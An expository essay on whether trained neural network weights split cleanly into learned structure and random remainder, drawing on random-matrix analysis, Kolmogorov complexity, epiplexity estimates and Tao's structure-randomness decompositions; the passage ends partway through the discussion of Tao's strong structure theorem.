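# Do trained neural networks split cleanly into structure and randomness?

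## What it means to split a trained network into structure and randomness

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained weights combine the initial random values with the changes made by training, and several methods for analysing networks depend on being able to separate the two.

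Structure is the part of a trained network that a description shorter than the network can capture, within a stated computing budget and tolerance (the size of error the analyst agrees to ignore). The remainder is what is left after removing that structure, and a two-part split treats it as a typical random draw. Some regularity may fit neither part because it is too weak or spread out, or because describing it takes too much computation. Most of the disagreement is about how much of this partial structure there is.

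### Weights, training and activations

In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest common design, numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a grid of weights (the weight matrix) and then applies a simple function to every entry of the result. The usual choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, works with networks of this form. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* writes one with $L$ hidden layers as

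$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big),$$

where $x$ is the input, each $W$ is a weight matrix and $\phi$ is the ReLU. With four hidden layers, each 256 numbers wide, that makes five matrices and 327,680 weights. The numbers that come out of the hidden layers on a given input are the network's activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

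To initialise a network with layers of width $n$, ARC draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard choice that keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. At width 256, a typical weight is about 0.09 in size. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a random batch of examples, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error on that batch, and moves every weight slightly in that direction.

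### One matrix, taken apart

Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs. Suppose that initialisation supplied the small irregular entries on the left, and that training then added 1 to every entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.3&0.1\\-0.1&0.2&0.3\\0.3&-0.2&-0.1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.7&1.1\\0.9&1.2&1.3\\1.3&0.8&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The learned part has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Low-rank matrices have short descriptions. A 256-by-256 matrix of rank one takes at most 512 numbers to write down, compared with 65,536 for an arbitrary matrix of the same size.

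An analyst who has only the sum on the right can look for the pattern with a singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions. The factor by which the matrix stretches each input direction is a singular value. The sum has singular values 3.15, 0.51 and 0.16, while the random part alone has 0.56, 0.30 and 0.12. The sum's largest value is far above anything the random part would produce. It reflects the learned pattern, since the input (1, 1, 1) comes out 3.14 times as long. The other two values are within the random range. Analysts call the values that a purely random matrix would also have the bulk, and the values beyond that range outliers.

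If training adds 0.1 to every entry instead of 1, the pattern is just as regular, and one number still describes it. But the singular values of the sum are now 0.56, 0.50 and 0.16, and the largest matches that of the random part to two decimal places. There is no outlier, so this method doesn't detect the structure.

### Weights, activations or behaviour

The example splits weights, which an analyst can do without any data. Activations also depend on the input. Goodfire, an interpretability company, notes that the most popular decomposition methods operate on activations. One of these is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. But structure in the activations doesn't necessarily come from training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025)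 applied sparse autoencoders to transformers (the architecture behind language models) with random weights and got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained ones. A plausible reason is that text has regularity of its own, some of which passes through even random weights.

One can also ignore a network's internals and split its input-output behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Only the first 10 bits matter, and over the 1,024 settings of those bits the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of cases. The fact that only 10 bits matter is structure, and it can be stated briefly. The 49% has no further explanation, since 1,024 coin flips often land that far from half, and the only way to learn the figure is to check the cases. ARC calls this unexplainable randomness.

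A split of one object, such as the weights, does not carry over to another, such as the function. Reordering the units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not the function. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. A tidy account of a network's behaviour on the training data is therefore weak evidence about its weights.

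### Why subtracting the initial weights does not settle it

The obvious split follows the history. Save the initial weights $W_0$, subtract them from the final weights $W_T$, and call the difference the learned part:

$$W_T = W_0 + \Delta W.$$

The sum is exact, and $W_0$ really is random. Neither term is quite what the analyst wants, though.

$\Delta W$ also contains noise. Each training step uses a random batch, so two runs from the same $W_0$ generally end with different weights. ARC counts both the initial weights and the random choices of data among the random bits of training. Some weight changes also leave the network's overall behaviour unchanged. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram plotted the weights of a small network during training and attributed spikes near the end to such "neutral changes".

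The initial weights $W_0$ carry part of the computation. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) overwrote one layer at a time in trained networks, without retraining. They either restored the layer's initial weights, which deletes $\Delta W$ there, or drew new random weights from the same distribution. One of their networks had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified MNIST handwritten digits. Restoring the first layer's initial weights ruined this network, but restoring those of any later layer barely harmed it. New random weights in any layer cut accuracy to the level of guessing.

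So the network could do without the learned change in its later layers, but it still needed the particular random draw those layers started from. This is probably because a random layer mixes its inputs in 256 arbitrary ways, and training fits the surrounding layers to those mixtures. A new draw produces different mixtures, which the surrounding layers do not fit. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each layer had moved during training, in two ways, and neither measure clearly tracked how well the layer survived a reset.

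Residual networks behave differently. Each block adds its output to a copy of its input, and the blocks that could be reset to their initial values without much harm could also be given new random values, perhaps because the copy dominates the sum. In a 152-layer residual network trained on small photographs, resetting single blocks to their initial values raised the error rate from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. Resetting all the tolerant layers together did not work well, but Zhang and colleagues found another grouping in which about half the layers could be reset at once. All of these networks are image classifiers from 2019, and the results may not transfer to language models.

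*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* studies transformers whose inner weights stay at their random initial values. Training changes only the embeddings, the tables that turn symbols into vectors and back, yet the transformers still perform algorithmic tasks. Subtracting the initial weights from the trained ones gives $\Delta W = 0$ in every inner layer, so this method would show nothing learned there, even though the computation runs through those layers.

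### Four criteria for a clean split

If a network's training history doesn't separate structure from randomness, an analyst needs another way to separate them and a standard for judging the split. Four criteria cover most of what people have meant by a good split.

The gap criterion requires a visible separation between the parts on some measured scale. The small matrix has such a gap, between 0.51 and 3.15, but the version with the weaker pattern does not.

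The randomness criterion requires the remainder to pass tests of randomness, meaning it looks like a typical draw from a distribution the analyst can name. Whether it passes depends on the tests used. For example, the decimal digits of π pass the usual statistical tests even though a short program can generate them.

Under the exchange criterion, an analyst can replace the remainder with a new draw from the same distribution and get a network that behaves the same within the tolerance. Deleting the remainder is a different test, because a layer may need some random mixing but no particular mixing. Passing tests of randomness is not enough to meet the criterion. A later layer of the MNIST network, reset to its initial values, is a genuine random draw and would pass any fair test of randomness, but replacing it with a fresh draw destroys the network. The analyst must also specify which behaviours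 have to stay the same. Gan and Isola report in *Neural Thickets* that specialists in particular tasks fill a substantial fraction of the neighbourhood around the weights of large, well-pretrained models, so a small random change might leave average performance unchanged but shift which tasks the network does well.

The stability criterion requires the split to stay the same when the tolerance changes. In the example with the strong pattern, an analyst can set the threshold anywhere between 0.51 and 3.15 and get the same two parts. Where singular values fall off smoothly, each change in the threshold moves some of them from one part to the other, so the "structure" depends partly on which threshold the analyst chose.

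### Whether there is a boundary to find

On one view, analysts can locate a boundary between structure and randomness. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared trained weight matrices with mathematical predictions for random ones. They could not reject randomness for most singular vectors, and only those with the largest singular values deviated. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) fitted the bulk of the singular values with a random-matrix distribution and placed the learned information in the large values above it. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) explains the bulk by noting that weights start out random and most of them change little. Such work often models a matrix as signal plus noise and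 counts the singular values inside the random range as noise, as in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025). ARC's version is broader because it does not tie the boundary to singular values. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher suggests that a very unusual set of weights may be a typical draw from a more structured distribution, and that describing this distribution would describe the structure. He also concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

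On the opposing view, trained networks have no clean boundary between structure and randomness. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, also modeled weights as a sum of noise and signal. In small or older networks, they found a size that cleanly separates the two. In nearly every large modern network they examined, including the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception, they found no such size. They attribute this to training, which they say produces correlations at every size. When they cut a small network's batch size from 500 to 2, its spectrum changed continuously from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and its accuracy on new data improved. A related argument starts from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. If each feature spreads over many weights and each weight serves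 many features, nearly every weight holds some structure, usually only a little. A two-part split is then an approximation whose quality varies.

These positions conflict less directly than they seem to. Martin and Mahoney's evidence concerns singular values, and a matrix without a gap in its singular values may still have a short description of another kind. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to ARC's proposal, but ARC has no worked example for a realistic trained network. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, raises a different difficulty, which is that some phenomena in a network have no real explanation and it is unclear how to distinguish them from the ones that need explaining. A commenter who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that this distinction is unnecessary, because one explanation, about as large as the network, would cover the structure, and an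 estimator would account for the endless unstructured details by computing for longer. If this worked, the description would stay fixed while the accuracy improved, which is close to what the stability criterion requires. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's new executive director, rates it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but "less than 50-50" that finding them for neural networks is tractable.

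### What depends on the answer

Someone interpreting a network needs to know when the analysis is complete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. Goodfire describes the work as first breaking the network into simpler parts, then forming and testing hypotheses about them. An analyst who has described everything except a remainder is finished if that remainder is a typical random draw, but if it is partly structured, it may contain mechanisms that nobody has examined.

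ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof about a network must allow for every way in which its parts could interact, including interactions that are incidental to the behaviour. Suppose there are 10,000 error terms of size 0.001 each. Without information about their signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. If the signs are independent coin flips, the total will typically be around 0.1. ARC considers it too hard to prove that structure is absent, so it assumes absence by default and revises the estimate when someone points structure out. In this example, the assumption makes the estimate a hundred times smaller than the total a proof must allow for, but if training has lined up the signs, the true total could be 10 while the estimate stays near 0.1.

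The assumption holds by construction at initialisation, when the weights are random. ARC can already produce mechanistic estimates for such networks, which deduce a network's average output from its weights without running it. For wide networks, these estimates are more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of compute. The method relies on the weights being random, and after training they no longer are, even in tiny models. ARC's *AlgZoo* says that a mechanistic estimate as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough for one trained network of 432 parameters.

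## Defining the split by description length

If structure is whatever a shorter description can capture, one way to find the split is to find a network's shortest description and see how it divides. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, makes this idea exact. The theory deals with strings of bits, and a network's weights can be written as one. At 32 bits per weight, the 327,680 weights in ARC's example network become a string of about 10.5 million bits.

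### Two-part codes

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Switching to another programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Most strings are nearly incompressible because there are few short programs. Fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a program at least $c$ bits shorter than itself.

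Complexity alone doesn't separate structure from randomness. A million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits, although, as ARC remarks of random strings, one sentence covers everything important about them. A two-part code makes the separation. Its first part describes a model, which in the simplest version is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes $x$. Its second part gives the position of $x$ in a list of the set's members, which takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. Together the parts amount to a program for $x$, so

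$$K(x) \le K(S) + \log_2|S| + \text{constant}.$$

Each choice of $S$ gives a possible split, with $K(S)$ bits of structure and $\log_2|S|$ bits of randomness. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of astronomical observations, where the laws of gravity are the structure and the particular settings of the observed bodies are the randomness. The split treats everything as random if $S$ is the set of all strings as long as $x$, and everything as structure if $S$ contains only $x$.

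### A string that splits cleanly

For example, a string of a million bits might contain about 10% ones, placed at random as if by flips of a biased coin. The model is the set of all million-bit strings with the same number of ones. Stating that number takes about 20 bits, because there are 1,000,001 possibilities. The set has roughly $2^{469{,}000}$ members, so identifying the string within it takes about 469,000 bits. This two-part description is about 531,000 bits shorter than the string, and if the string is a typical member of the set, no other description is noticeably shorter. The string therefore splits into about 20 bits of structure and 469,000 bits of randomness, plus a small fixed program that interprets them.

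The 20 bits are the string's sophistication, a quantity that Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988. It is the length of the simplest model that still gives a nearly shortest two-part code:

$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min\{K(S) : x \in S,\; K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

The analyst chooses the slack $c$. The definition requires the simplest such model because the set containing only $x$ also gives a nearly shortest code, but using it would count all the noise as structure. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses a version in which the model is a computable function instead of a set.

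Sophistication is a single number, and the structure function, which Kolmogorov proposed in 1974, shows where it comes from. For each budget of $\alpha$ bits for the model, it gives the fewest bits that the second part can take:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2|S| : x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

For the string above, the curve starts near 1,000,000 and falls to 469,000 at a budget of 20 bits. After that, each extra bit in the model shortens the second part by only one bit, because the model is just copying noise. Kolmogorov's only written record of the proposal is a short abstract, in which he reserved the term "probabilistically random" for strings whose curve reaches this one-for-one slope at a small budget.

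### Two networks described by rules

Suppose an analyst describes two trained networks by listing rules, such as "these 500 weights are nearly equal". Each rule takes 100 bits to state. In network A, ten rules save 10,000 bits each, and further rules save nothing. In network B, rule $j$ saves $10{,}000/j$ bits, so the first rule saves 10,000 bits, the second 5,000 and the hundredth 100.

A's curve has a kink at ten rules. Each bit used to describe the first ten rules saves 100 bits, and later rules add length without saving any bits. B's curve flattens gradually, with no kink. Minimising the total length still gives a cut for B near rule 100, where a rule saves exactly as many bits as it takes to describe. The net saving there is about 41,900 bits, but it is nearly as large at 50 rules (40,000) and at 200 rules (38,800), so the minimum is very shallow.

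Other reasonable criteria put B's cut elsewhere, while A's never moves:

| Where the analyst stops | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest total description | 10 rules | about 100 rules |
| Fewest rules within 1,000 bits of the shortest total | 10 rules | 62 rules |
| Coarse sophistication | 10 rules | about 50 rules |
| Tolerance of 1,000 bits: ignore any rule that saves less | 10 rules | 10 rules |

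The entry of 62 rules is sophistication with a slack of 1,000 bits. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that Koppel's definition may be unstable, and that Antunes and Fortnow introduced coarse sophistication as a more robust version. Coarse sophistication adds the slack to the length of the model and minimises the sum, so the analyst no longer has to choose an arbitrary slack. For network B, however, it gives one more answer without settling which is right. The criterion always yields a cut, and only the shape of the curve shows whether that cut is natural.

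Stopping at break-even helps guard against patterns that arise by chance. An analyst can state $2^{100}$ different rules in 100 bits, and in a purely random string some of them will hold by luck and save about 100 bits. A rule that saves fewer bits than it takes to state is therefore no evidence of structure, though it may still describe something that training produced. If B's list ran to 10,000 rules, the rules after the hundredth would together save about 46,000 bits, almost as much as the 51,900 bits that the first hundred save before subtracting the bits needed to state them. Stating the later rules would take 990,000 bits, so the shortest description leaves all of this partial structure in the remainder.

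### The theory allows almost any curve

Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that curves like B's are possible. Their theorem concerns $\lambda_x(\alpha)$, the length of the shortest two-part code for $x$ whose model takes at most $\alpha$ bits. For a string of length $n$ and complexity $k$, this curve never rises, starts at $n$ or below, and reaches $k$ by $\alpha = k$. Conversely, any whole-number curve that meets these conditions is the curve of some string of length $n$ and complexity close to $k$.

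The string's curve can differ from the target, in height and along the budget axis, by about as many bits as it takes to specify the target. If the target has a simple formula, this difference is tiny compared with the length of a string of millions of bits. The theory therefore doesn't require a kink, and a string's curve can have one early kink, have several, bend smoothly like network B's, or stay high until the model is nearly as complex as the string itself.

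The theorem shows only that such strings exist, not which curves trained networks have. Vereshchagin and Vitányi expect an early drop when the data are very plentiful compared with the complexity of the process that generated them, and no early drop when a complex process generated a small sample. The process that generates a language model's weights includes its training text, which usually takes far more bits than the weights, so it isn't safe to assume an early drop for such a network.

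The same paper also connects description length to the randomness of the remainder. The randomness deficiency of $x$ in a set $S$ is $\log_2|S| - K(x \mid S)$, where $K(x \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $S$. It is near zero when $x$ is a typical member of $S$, and large when $x$ has some special property that most members lack. For each model budget $\alpha$, the smallest deficiency of $x$ in any set within that budget equals $\lambda_x(\alpha) - K(x)$, up to terms of order $\log n$.

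The shortest code at a given budget leaves the most typical remainder possible at that budget, even if no budget is a natural stopping point. If 100 rules give the best possible description of network B, stopping at ten rules makes the total description 13,600 bits longer, and the remainder falls short of a typical draw by about that much. Stopping at ten in network A leaves no shortfall.

### What nobody can compute or prove

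No program can compute $K(x)$ for every string, and the structure function is uncomputable for the same reason. An analyst can run more and more candidate programs and keep the shortest description found so far. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) points out that this search eventually reaches the true structure function from above. But the analyst never knows when it has, because a program that is still running might print a shorter description. The smallest achievable deficiency is even harder to estimate, because no procedure can approach it steadily from above or from below, so the analyst can keep improving the model without learning how good it is.

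A theorem of Gregory Chaitin also limits what can be proved about complexity. Every formal system has some number $L$ such that no proof in the system shows that a specific string has complexity above $L$. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits, and that a similar limit applies to sophistication. Although an analyst can demonstrate structure by exhibiting a short description, nobody can prove that a million-bit remainder has no pattern, or that a given network holds a million bits of structure. In practice, according to *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), researchers instead use standard model-selection criteria, such as minimising the two-part code over a limited list of candidate models.

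Unlimited computing time causes a different problem by making almost everything about a trained network describable. AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, without using any human games. ARC observes that a short program and a random seed could in principle reproduce its weights, because the program would encode the rules and the learning algorithm. By Kolmogorov's measure, the weights therefore contain almost no information beyond that program and seed. That description is of little use to someone who wants to know what the network has learned, and ARC speculates that a series of longer but faster programs might describe it better.

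### How computing time moves the boundary

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Suppose one stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can try all $2^{256}$ seeds, find one that reproduces the string, and describe the string with the generator's code and those 256 bits. An observer who has the same string but not the seed, and only a realistic amount of time, can do no better than to write out a million apparently random bits.

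This applies to networks because their "random" initial weights usually come from such a generator. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The initial weights $W_0$ therefore have a short exact description. They count as random only for an analyst who lacks the seed and can't search for it.

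The definition therefore needs a computing limit, but simply adding one to sophistication fails. When sophistication is defined with functions, the model is a program that must halt on every input, and the second part of the description is the input that makes it print $x$. The halting requirement excludes a bare interpreter, a tiny program that runs any program given as input and would shift the entire description into the second part. Under a time limit, however, the interpreter can be given a timer so that it always halts. It then qualifies as a model for every string, so all strings have the same tiny amount of structure.

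Finzi and colleagues avoid this by using probability distributions as models. A model is a program $P$ that can, within $T$ steps, both draw samples and compute the probability of any given string. For a random source of data $X$, they choose the program with the shortest expected total,

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\},$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. Ties go to the shorter program. The length $|P^*|$ is the epiplexity $S_T(X)$, the structure visible to an observer with $T$ steps. The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$, the randomness that remains for that observer.

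The output of a secure generator provably has entropy within a few bits of its full length $n$ and epiplexity of at most a small constant, apart from an error term proportional to the tiny advantage an efficient test may have in telling the output from random bits. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Under similar assumptions, some sources provably have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of $n$. This lower bound is weak, far below the growth estimated for real data.

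Epiplexity is a property of a source of data, and a trained network is a single object, so an analyst would need a distribution over weights to apply the definition to them, for example from many training runs with different seeds. Epiplexity more directly provides an estimate of how much information training moves from the data into a network, but it doesn't indicate which weights hold that information.

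### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. They encode a network's training process, which a receiver can repeat to rebuild the weights. Storing every weight instead would greatly overstate the network's information content, especially for a large network trained on little data.

The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve. At each step, the network's loss on a new piece of data is the number of bits needed to encode that piece with the network's current predictions. Adding up the losses gives a code for the training data and the final network together. Subtracting what the same data would cost under the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

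$$|P| \approx \sum_i \big(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)\big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the data at step $i$ and $P_i$ is the network before it trains on them. This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss averages 0.5 bits per token (a word or word fragment) above its final value over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits. Random data give an estimate near zero because the loss never falls, and very simple data give a low one because it falls at once.

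The loss-curve estimate isn't rigorous, since it subtracts one upper bound from another, and a program of the estimated length may not run within the time limit. A more careful method trains a student network on text that a teacher network generates. A sender who knows both networks can transmit each training example in a number of bits roughly equal to the divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's. Adding up these bits gives the length of an actual code for the student, with a known running time. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

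With either method, the researchers vary the network's size and the amount of training to find the shortest total code for each computing budget. For the loss-curve method with ample compute, the best number of training tokens approaches the number of tokens in the dataset being encoded, because of the same break-even as in network B. Suppose the network has trained on $D$ tokens, and a little more training would lower its final loss by a small amount $d$. The extra training would add about $D \cdot d$ bits to the estimated length of the network and save $d$ bits on each token of the dataset. If the dataset has $\mathcal{D}$ tokens, the added and saved bits balance at $D = \mathcal{D}$ for any steadily falling loss curve.

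Researchers often find that loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Finzi and colleagues calculate that epiplexity then grows in proportion to $\mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.3$, a dataset ten times as large has about five times the epiplexity. A power law has no kink, so on this evidence the structure that networks learn from natural data accumulates more like B's than like A's, and the amount that counts as structure depends on how much data the analyst wants to explain.

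### What the estimates show

The clearest experiments use cellular automata, rows of zeros and ones in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state, using 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the transformers quickly learned to predict perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the estimated entropy was maximal and the estimated epiplexity was zero. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly with more compute, so both were substantial. The three programs that generate the data are almost identical in length, and an observer with unlimited time would find almost nothing to learn in the data from any of them.

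More compute can also shrink the structural part. In another experiment with rule 54, the researchers compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that work through the intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct networks gave the shorter total code, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased, probably because they were learning how the rule's patterns travel and collide. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter code and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned the short rule itself and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly. A description of the learned patterns would be accurate for the direct networks but unnecessary for the step-by-step ones. Finzi and colleagues consider this reversal uncommon and expect that more compute usually reveals more structure in natural data.

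A network may even need structure that the process behind its data lacks. Researchers applied four steps of rule 30 to 32 random bits, hid some of those bits from a network and trained it to predict the result. Generating the data requires only the rule, but predicting the result also requires a way to infer the hidden bits. Estimated epiplexity grew with the number of hidden bits as long as that number stayed small, and the computing time needed to learn the task grew exponentially. Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Transformers that saw the final position of a chess game before its moves had higher epiplexity than those that saw the moves first. They later matched the others on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead.

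For natural data, the structural part was small in every case. The experiments trained networks with up to 160 million parameters on at most 5 billion tokens, with a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, where more than 99% of the information counted as random. An extrapolation from published loss curves to a trillion tokens and $10^{25}$ operations again gave the most structure for language and the least for images. The 99% figure describes the image data and doesn't imply that 99% of the weights in an image model are random.

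### Dependence on the model class

Every result so far depends on which descriptions the analyst allows, but in the abstract theory this choice matters little. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) justifies using finite sets because probability distributions and functions that always halt give the same curve, up to terms of the order of $\log n$. For the million-bit string, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, as large as the string's entire structural part, so the theory can only just resolve that example. For a network with many thousands of bits of structure, the discrepancy would be negligible. The storage format also matters little, because rewriting the weights with a short, reversible program that works on every string shifts the curve by at most about that program's length.

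This robustness holds only for model classes broad enough to include every computable pattern. Vereshchagin and Vitányi caution that their results don't carry over directly to the narrower families that statisticians normally use, and analysts of networks also use narrow families. Consider a 256-by-256 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually perpendicular. A one-line formula can generate all 65,536 entries, so an analyst who allows short programs would find the matrix almost entirely structured. But its 256 singular values all equal 16, so no low-rank matrix approximates it well, and an analyst who allows only low-rank descriptions would find almost no structure in it.

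Epiplexity estimates have the same dependence, because a pattern that the chosen networks can't learn counts as randomness. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture and training method among their sources of error, but believe they usually don't change the results qualitatively. Their experiment with rule 54 is an exception, since allowing step-by-step networks as well as direct ones sharply reduced the estimated structure at high budgets.

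## Defining the split by the tests the remainder must pass

Nobody can prove that a large remainder has no pattern at all, but an analyst can often show that it has none of the patterns on a given list. Combinatorics, the branch of mathematics that includes the study of graphs, has a well-developed theory built on this weaker demand, and the mathematician Terence Tao has set it out in several essays. Tao (2007), in *Structure and randomness in combinatorics*, writes an object $f$ as a sum of three parts:

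$$f = f_{\text{str}} + f_{\text{psd}} + f_{\text{err}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{str}}$ is structured, $f_{\text{err}}$ is a small error, and $f_{\text{psd}}$ is pseudorandom, meaning that a given family of tests cannot distinguish it from noise. The analyst chooses the tests and the tolerance before starting, and different choices give different splits of the same object. The strongest theorems need the error term, which a two-part split omits.

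### Tests and correlations

The object $f$ can be any list of numbers, such as the entries of a weight matrix or a network's outputs on every possible input. Its energy is the average of its squared entries, and the analyst scales the list so that the energy is at most 1. A test is another list $v$ of the same length, also with energy at most 1. The correlation $\langle f, v\rangle$ is the average of the products of matching entries. An object is pseudorandom at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if its correlation with every test lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It is structured if it is a weighted sum of a few tests, so the analyst uses the same tests to detect structure and to describe it.

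For functions that take in bits and output 1 or −1, parities are a common family of tests. A parity looks at some of the input bits and outputs 1 if an even number of them are ones, and −1 otherwise. Tao gives the example of a function that outputs 1 if the number of pairs of ones in its input is even, and −1 if it is odd. With 20 input bits, its correlation with every parity is only about 0.001 in size, so it passes these tests and counts as noise. If the analyst adds tests that multiply bits together in pairs, the function is itself one of the tests and counts as pure structure.

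Trained weights can behave similarly. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) examined networks that had learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. Each weight matrix used its full rank, so low-rank tests on single matrices would miss the learned algorithm, which lay in correlations between matrices. The task is tiny, and large networks may be different, but testing one matrix at a time cannot rule out this kind of structure.

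### The energy-increment algorithm

A simple procedure produces a split for any object and any family of tests:

1. Put all of $f$ in the remainder $r$ and nothing in the structured part.
2. Look for a test $v$ whose correlation with $r$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size. If there is none, stop.
3. Subtract $cv$ from the remainder and add it to the structured part, where $c = \langle r, v\rangle / \langle v, v\rangle$. Go back to step 2.

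The choice of $c$ removes all of the remainder's correlation with $v$. By Pythagoras' theorem, it also lowers the remainder's energy by $\langle r, v\rangle^2/\langle v, v\rangle$, which is at least $\varepsilon^2$ because the test's energy is at most 1. The energy starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the procedure stops after at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ moves. This limit is 100 moves at a tolerance of 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01.

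These limits don't depend on the length of the list or the number of tests. Tao's essay *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes* uses the same argument but tracks the energy of the structured part instead of the remainder. That energy rises towards a maximum of 1, and the method is named for this increase. The limit applies only to the number of moves, and finding a suitable test in step 2 may be slow or infeasible.

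Changing only the tolerance can turn ARC's 100-bit circuit from almost entirely random to almost entirely structured. The circuit's output depends on only 10 of the bits, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits are like coin flips. Suppose the outputs are written as 1 and −1 and the tests are parities. Any parity that involves one of the other 90 bits has zero correlation with the circuit, and the remaining 1,024 parities have correlations of around 0.03 by chance. At a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm typically moves one or two parities into the structured part and leaves about 98% of the energy in the remainder. At 0.01, it moves about 750 and leaves about 1%.

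The shortest description would not include those 750 parities, because listing them takes far more bits than copying the table of 1,024 outputs. The algorithm does not penalize extra terms, so at a fine tolerance it includes noise in the structured part. The same thing happens with weight matrices. If the tests are rank-one matrices and the analyst always moves the one with the largest correlation, the algorithm removes singular values in order, starting with the largest. A purely random 256-by-256 matrix has correlations of up to about 0.125 with such tests. At a tolerance of 0.1, about 27 of its 256 components would count as structure, and at 0.15 none would. The tolerance must therefore exceed the largest correlation expected by chance.

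### A second scale

Tao considers the basic split not very useful in applications because its remainder is not random enough for the size of its structured part. If the structured part has 100 terms, the remainder may still have a correlation of 0.1 with every test. In a calculation that uses all 100 terms, these correlations could add up to 10, even though $f$ itself has size at most 1.

His strong structure theorem limits the remainder's correlation with each test according to the complexity of the structured part. The analyst picks any increasing function $F$. If the structured part has at most $M$ terms, with coefficients no larger than $M$, the remainder's correlation with every test must be at most $1/F(M)$. For example, if $F(M) = 2^M$ and $M = 10$, the limit is about 0.001.

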